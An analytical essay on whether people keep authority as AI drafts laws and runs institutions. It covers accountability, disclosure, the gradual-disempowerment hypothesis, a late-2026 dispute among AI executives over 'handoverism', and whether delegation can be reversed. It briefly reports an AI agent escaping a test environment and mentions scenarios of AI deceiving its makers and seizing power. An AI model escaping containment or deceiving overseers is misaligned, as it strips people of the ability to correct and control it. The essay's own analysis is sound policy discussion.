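In November 2026, the philosopher Sasha Mudd gave one reason to care about authorship even if AI drafts become better laws. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) sets out her argument against judging thinking only by its products, a habit she calls the output standard. This habit starts when institutions score an activity by what it produces. An essay then becomes a deliverable, and writing it looks like waste once a machine can produce it more cheaply. Because the institution measures only the product, it gets no sign that it has lost anything.

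Mudd draws on Kant to explain what is lost when a machine does the work. People learn to judge by judging. They improve by giving reasons and answering criticism, and repeating this forms habits such as attention and a willingness to be wrong, so the activity is part of the good it produces. Mudd writes that "output equivalence should not therefore be taken to entail normative substitutability". If a machine writes a student's essay, the student misses this practice even if the essay is equally good.

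Mudd's argument is convincing for schools, which exist to develop people, but less so for legislatures, which exist to serve the public. The public wouldn't want worse laws just so that legislators can grow as people. The argument still partly applies, because a democracy needs citizens and representatives who can judge, and they practise by reasoning in public. A parliament could pass good laws for a decade by relying on AI drafts and then find that none of its members knew how to argue about a new problem.

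The argument from accountability is more direct. Voters can remove a legislator whose laws turn out badly, whether or not she understood them, so they keep some control even over laws that AI wrote. But elections are rare, and each covers hundreds of decisions. Between elections, voters depend on representatives who can explain a law, hear that it is hurting someone and work out what to change. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer whom McQue interviewed, objects that nobody can hold AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words. Models can produce explanations, but these may not match how the text came about, and a model holds no office from which voters could remove it.

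*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that where life or liberty is at stake, a machine's decision can be unjust even if experts agree that it was the right one, because respect for the person requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. If software gives a prisoner a fair sentence, nobody has taken that responsibility.

The opposing argument is that people are owed good outcomes first. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year, and its officials get 8% wrong while an AI system gets 3% wrong. Insisting on human decisions would mean 5,000 more wrong decisions every year, and many would fall on people who can't pay their rent. Someone who wrongly loses her income gains little from knowing that a person made the decision. Defenders of human authorship often compare AI with an ideal official who reads every file, but a real official may be unwell and have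 only eleven minutes for each case.

For claims like these, the outcome argument should usually win, provided that a person can reopen a case and has the time and knowledge to change it. That condition also protects outcomes. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Dutch welfare system that falsely accused 30,000 parents of fraud and left them without recourse. If officials had listened to the first few hundred parents, they could have spared most of the rest. And an agency can trust the 3% figure only if people who don't rely on the system check a sample of its decisions.

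No one can measure a law's error rate until people have decided what the law is for. An AI system might show that a tax deduction would increase investment by more than a credit of the same cost, but someone still has to decide whether the extra investment matters more than the incomes of people in the 12% tax bracket.

### What disclosure rules could ask

Current rules mostly concern whether someone used AI. According to Suvanto and colleagues, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. Its guidance isn't binding. European Parliament staff have had to disclose AI use since 2024, but the members they work for don't have to disclose it for speeches or amendments. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, told members in November 2026 that they remain personally responsible for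 every legislative decision. The Parliament's administration is preparing guidelines on openness, confidentiality and checking, but binding rules for members might require changing the Rules of Procedure. In Washington, an aide who uses Claude for much of his work told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he doesn't know all the rules.

New EU transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for people who use AI only for editing. The exception makes sense for correcting spelling, but in a bill it could also cover many changes of substance, since replacing "credit" with "deduction" may look like an edit.

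Detectors alone can't enforce disclosure. Suvanto and colleagues replaced several words in one AI-written passage, and their detector still flagged it, though with less confidence. When they asked Gemini to make the passage sound more human, some versions scored just below the threshold for flagging. A false accusation could also damage the career of a member who wrote every word herself.

As AI use becomes routine, a general label for AI use will soon appear on almost everything, and readers will learn very little from it. A more useful label would list the choices that AI influenced, such as which options the sponsor considered, and who checked them. A committee could then ask the sponsor to explain, without her aide or laptop, why the bill uses a deduction, which alternatives she rejected and what evidence would make her change it. She might answer well even if she had a great deal of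 help with the bill.

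## Could people lose influence over institutions though each step looks useful?

Legislators who draft with AI can still reject a bill, and voters can still replace the legislators, but those powers could weaken without anyone abolishing them. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

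Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies, officials and customers choose AI because it is cheaper or better, and each system does what its user asked. After enough of these choices, people can no longer steer society. The researchers think this loss could be permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction. Many other warnings about AI instead describe a sudden disaster in which a system deceives its makers and seizes power.

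### Why institutions need people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions partly through explicit control, such as voting, striking or buying from a competitor. They also have influence because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A king who let his whole population starve would have nobody to farm his land or guard his palace. Kulveit and colleagues call this second kind of influence implicit, and say its importance is hard to recognise because no society has ever been without it.

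AI weakens people's implicit influence over institutions as it takes over work that only people could do. It can weaken explicit control too, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Competition also makes it expensive to hold back from using AI. If one supermarket chain has people approve every order while its rival lets AI buy stock within seconds, the slower chain may lose customers until it copies the rival or closes.

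If two further premises are true, the problem is harder to contain. The first is that institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The second is that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who lose influence over one may lose it over the others.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether the decline began with AI, since societies may have already begun to put output ahead of human flourishing. If they had, there would be reason to look for other causes too, but AI wouldn't be harmless. A company that cares only about output still has to pay and keep its workers, but it wouldn't have to if AI could replace them.

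### Workers, audiences and soldiers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% for over a century, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and households would have less to spend and so less say over what companies make, unless they got money in some other way.

Employers already have reasons besides price to prefer AI. They must follow rules on minimum wages and safety when they hire people, but few similar rules apply when they use AI. Expecting automation can also make it happen sooner. A student who thinks AI will do a job in ten years has less reason to train for it, so companies will find fewer trained people when they decide whether to automate.

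People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose their income rises from 80 to 160 while the economy grows from 100 to 1,600. They can buy twice as much at the old prices, but they now direct 10% of spending instead of 80%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy so far that people struggled to afford food.

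Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief spreads only if people repeat it, so one that destroys its followers eventually stops spreading. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then lead models from other companies to behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence that culture could stop depending on people.

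Governments need people to pay taxes and to staff offices, courts and armies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may not give the order. Automated police and weapons would remove that restraint. If AI systems come to draft and interpret most laws, citizens might need AI to find out what the law requires.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

The effect on government is easiest to see in its budget. Suppose a country raises 100 a year, 90 from taxes on people's work and spending and 10 from taxes on AI companies. A school programme that costs 5 a year would eventually raise people's output, and the taxes they pay, by 10%. That would bring in an extra 9 a year, so a finance minister who cared only about revenue would still want it.

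Twenty years later the AI companies pay 290 and everyone else pays 10. The programme still costs 5 but now brings in only 1. The government is three times as rich and can easily afford it, but the programme now loses money, so the government needs another reason to want educated citizens.

Citizens can also no longer seriously threaten the government with a strike. A general strike that halved people's output would once have cost the government 45% of its revenue, but now it would cost less than 2%. Many people have lost their jobs and live on a basic income that the government pays from the AI companies' taxes, so the government can now withhold money from them. It therefore risks much less than before if it restricts protests or delays an election.

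These numbers are invented, but some governments already rely largely on revenue that doesn't come from taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many depend on oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. The evidence is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one.

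But oil states are an imperfect test because they still need human soldiers, police and officials. A government with capable AI might need far fewer of all three. Norway's experience suggests that strong democratic institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the state also stopped needing people to run it.

### How one loss leads to another

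Kulveit and colleagues point out that the connections between institutions can spread harm, though people usually expect them to act as checks, as when governments regulate companies or journalists criticise governments. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both politicians and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could likewise use its profits to win looser rules, which would bring it more profit and influence.

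Fixing a problem in one system can also make problems in another worse. A basic income would restore people's spending power, but it would make them depend on the state while the state was becoming less dependent on them. If governments regulated AI-made culture to protect the public, they would gain more control over what the public hears about the government.

The tobacco case also supports a more hopeful view, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. Doctors published the evidence, journalists reported it and voters supported the restrictions. Those people still had influence of their own, even though the industry had money and a long head start. The argument for permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence nearly everywhere before they respond.

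### What is evidence and what is forecast

History offers reasonable support for the claim that institutions respond to people they need. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive partly because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. But historians cannot observe a state that needs almost nobody, so any claim about how such a state would behave is a forecast.

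There is also some evidence that restraint puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a test environment. But the pause also shows that a company can hold back for a while without being driven out of business, though it is unknown for how long.

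The claim that AI will replace people in most work remains a forecast. A large fall in the share of income that goes to workers would be strong evidence for it, but the historical figures Kulveit and colleagues cite show no such fall. The claims that the loss of human influence will spread to every major institution and become irreversible have the least support. Each step in the argument is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how likely the whole sequence is. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates about a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, but he bases this on personal judgement rather than a calculation from data.

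### What to measure

People could grow richer as they lost influence, so ordinary economic statistics might not reveal the loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also want to track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the most widely read or watched material was created mostly by AI. Their political indicators include how complex laws have become, how much courts and security forces use AI, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

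The last of these is the most useful and probably the hardest to measure. The others could rise without a loss of influence. If a city lets AI schedule its buses, AI makes thousands more decisions a day, but residents may get the routes they asked for sooner. If AI schedules only ten routes but nobody can get a bus stop moved, residents have lost influence even though AI makes fewer decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful AI from harmful replacement as an open research question.

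To help answer this question, a city could record how often residents ask it to change an AI-made decision, how often it agrees, and whether the change is still in force a year later. If residents keep objecting but the city reverses fewer and fewer decisions, someone should find out whether the decisions have improved or the residents have lost influence.

### Would property and votes protect people?

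One objection is that people own the AI companies and can vote for whoever governs those companies. If AI makes a country ten times richer, the companies' owners can spend the profits as they like, and voters can tax the owners. People can also have influence without working. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies compete for their votes.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good precedent for losing relative power but a poor one for financial ruin, since many aristocrats remained rich. Their power also passed to other people rather than to machines. Many households own little apart from their ability to work, so they could lose influence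 long before owners of capital did.

Legal rights also depend on people who enforce them. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026), who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could stop "the encroaching spirit of power". A retired person's vote counts because officials tally it honestly and police obey the winner. If AI did those jobs, her vote would count only as long as whoever controlled the AI wanted it to. Madison's answer was to give each branch of government the means to resist the others. This suggests that courts, electoral offices and the army should keep people who have real power to refuse, even where AI could do the work more cheaply.

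Institutions also change slowly. Licences, contracts, union agreements and habits can keep people in their jobs for years after AI could replace them, which gives everyone else time to notice a problem. But legislatures are slow to write protective rules too. Ball told Wiblin, a podcast host, that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because people should feel an impulse before government responds. This approach works well for a harm people can feel, such as dirty air, but less well for a loss of influence that arrives with rising incomes.

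### Citizens with AI of their own

AI could also give ordinary people more power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, imagines billions of AI systems working for eight billion people instead of one or two systems running everything. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have an AI system read her lease, find an illegal clause and write to her landlord.

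Her landlord can use AI too, but she may still gain more, because a large property company already had lawyers and she had none. This advantage could shrink if results depend on how much computing each side can buy. She also has to trust the company that supplies her AI, especially if her dispute is with that company. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that faithfully represent people as one remedy, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such delegates could keep up with the AI of companies and governments.

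AI might also help people coordinate. A country that requires human approval for important decisions, and gives up 5% of its growth as a result, falls behind its rival unless the rival does the same. AI could help the two countries forecast the effects of an agreement, find terms that both accept, and check that both comply. AI mediators have already helped small groups agree, though on policy questions with nothing at stake.

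Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on such tools, along with mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They consider limits on AI's influence mostly a stopgap, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they stand to gain from evading it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Coordination is the most direct answer to their argument about competition, but people have to achieve it while companies and governments still need their cooperation.

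### Machines or a few people?

Most people might lose power to a small group of humans rather than to AI. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described two possible futures in April 2026. In one, a handful of companies, presumably including OpenAI, control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the other, people hold power "in a decentralized way". In August he warned that most people could lose their say over how AI changes society, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

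The two accounts differ on whether anyone could still change the result. Suppose AI systems run most of a country's banks, and five executives can order them to lend more to small farms. If the systems obey and the banks survive, the executives hold the power. If any bank that overrules its AI soon loses its customers to the others, the executives have little power either, despite their positions.

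The difference matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Breaking one giant AI company into fifty would leave each owner with less power. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition forces companies to hand decisions to AI, and fifty rivals may compete harder than one monopolist. A country worried about both problems would need many competitors and rules that all of them have to follow.

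Concentration could also come first and lead to the rest. A few owners might gain control of most of the economy, then hand their own decisions to AI to stay ahead of one another. *Human empowerment in an AI society* suggests asking why a person who tries to grab power would succeed, which is a question about how people design institutions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a person no longer needs many others to cooperate. Human participation therefore protects against both dangers.

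### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public quarrel among AI companies in late 2026. Critics had begun to use the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity will, or should, entrust its future to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, OpenAI executive Dean Ball had said there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that this would happen. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

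On 25 November, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She also quoted an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says the slide came from a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

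Mills also cited remarks that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made in February. Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken up for human control, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

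Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", just as people should reject autocracy even if it decides faster. He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), while Axios stood by its report.

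Others disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for AI companies to replace human labour, so Amodei can't claim democratic support for the project. That objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta.

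The three executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. All of them reject government by AI, and all of their companies build AI that does more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable for a car or a drug, but harder to apply to a housing department where AI forecasts demand, ranks applicants, drafts the budget and proposes changes to the rules. Each of these is a task, but an official who only approves the combined result is no longer governing in any useful sense. The distinction therefore doesn't protect against gradual disempowerment unless someone also monitors the tasks' combined effect.

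On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Such limits might prevent a sudden loss of control, but they wouldn't restrict how many decisions people hand to less capable AI, so people could still lose influence gradually without superintelligence.

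### The case for handing over more

Supporters of delegation often start with self-driving cars. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 100, keeping human drivers means 900 more deaths a year. The same reasoning applies if AI can prevent more disasters or cure more patients than any person could. People who insist on deciding for themselves would then have to justify the deaths to the victims' families.

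The argument can go beyond safety, because "human control" always means control by particular people, and human rulers have started wars and caused famines. Many citizens might prefer a well-behaved AI system to a dictator with an obedient one. According to Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*, the blogger Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with them, he would rather let it choose a direction for humanity.

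People can also exercise authorship over institutions by choosing to delegate. Many parliaments let an independent central bank set interest rates because they expect politicians to be tempted to cut rates before an election. The public doesn't lose its authority when it decides, for reasons it can explain, that someone else will choose better.

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligence at all. Boaz Barak, for example, wants to use AI monitoring and control to keep people in charge. Mowshowitz says this plan needs a cap on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If superintelligence arrives anyway, a carefully planned handover may be better than an accidental one.

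### The case for keeping the final say

Delegation is easiest to defend where people have agreed on a goal, can measure the results and can take the decision back. The central bank example illustrates these conditions, perhaps more than its supporters intend. A central bank's governors serve fixed terms, outside economists can check its decisions against inflation figures, and parliament can rewrite its instructions. Reducing road deaths meets the first two conditions, but setting the direction of a civilisation meets neither, because people disagree about what that direction should be.

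Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an all-powerful AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity could consent to its rule. Tests before a handover show how a system behaves while people can still correct it, but they give only limited evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Even a perfectly obedient system could preserve a mistake. If people in 1800 had given control to a machine that followed the values of the day, it might have kept slavery and denied women the vote. Later generations changed those values by arguing and organising, and could act on the change because people still ran the institutions.

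An invented example shows how much it can matter whether people can reverse a decision to delegate. Suppose that handing a set of decisions to an AI has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 a year for 50 years, and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 20 a year over the same period. If people can take the decisions back after two bad years, the average outcome is a gain of 45.5 (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 40). If they can never take them back, it is a loss of 2.5 (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 1,000), even though the AI is equally good in both cases. This is why someone can favour delegating a great deal and still refuse to delegate permanently.

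### Could people take the decisions back?

People may become unable to take a decision back from AI even if they keep the legal right to do so. Suppose a city lets AI run its electricity grid. In the first year, engineers could take over within an hour. Ten years later, the AI has connected a million home batteries and adjusts them many times a second, which no person could do. The council can still vote to switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout. Nobody decided to make the arrangement permanent, and every improvement lowered residents' bills.

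To take over again, people would have to notice that something is wrong, know how to do the work, have the authority to step in and be able to withstand the disruption. Deskilling threatens their knowledge of the work, and gradual disempowerment threatens all four conditions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. They would then struggle to notice that something had gone wrong.

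The city could protect itself by having engineers run part of the grid by hand for a day every few months, and by refusing any upgrade that made this impossible. It could also give the AI authority for only five years at a time, with each renewal requiring a council vote. The council would renew every time if the only alternative were a blackout, but the practice days would give it a real choice. They would cost money and probably cause a few small power cuts, and a rival city that skipped them would have cheaper electricity.
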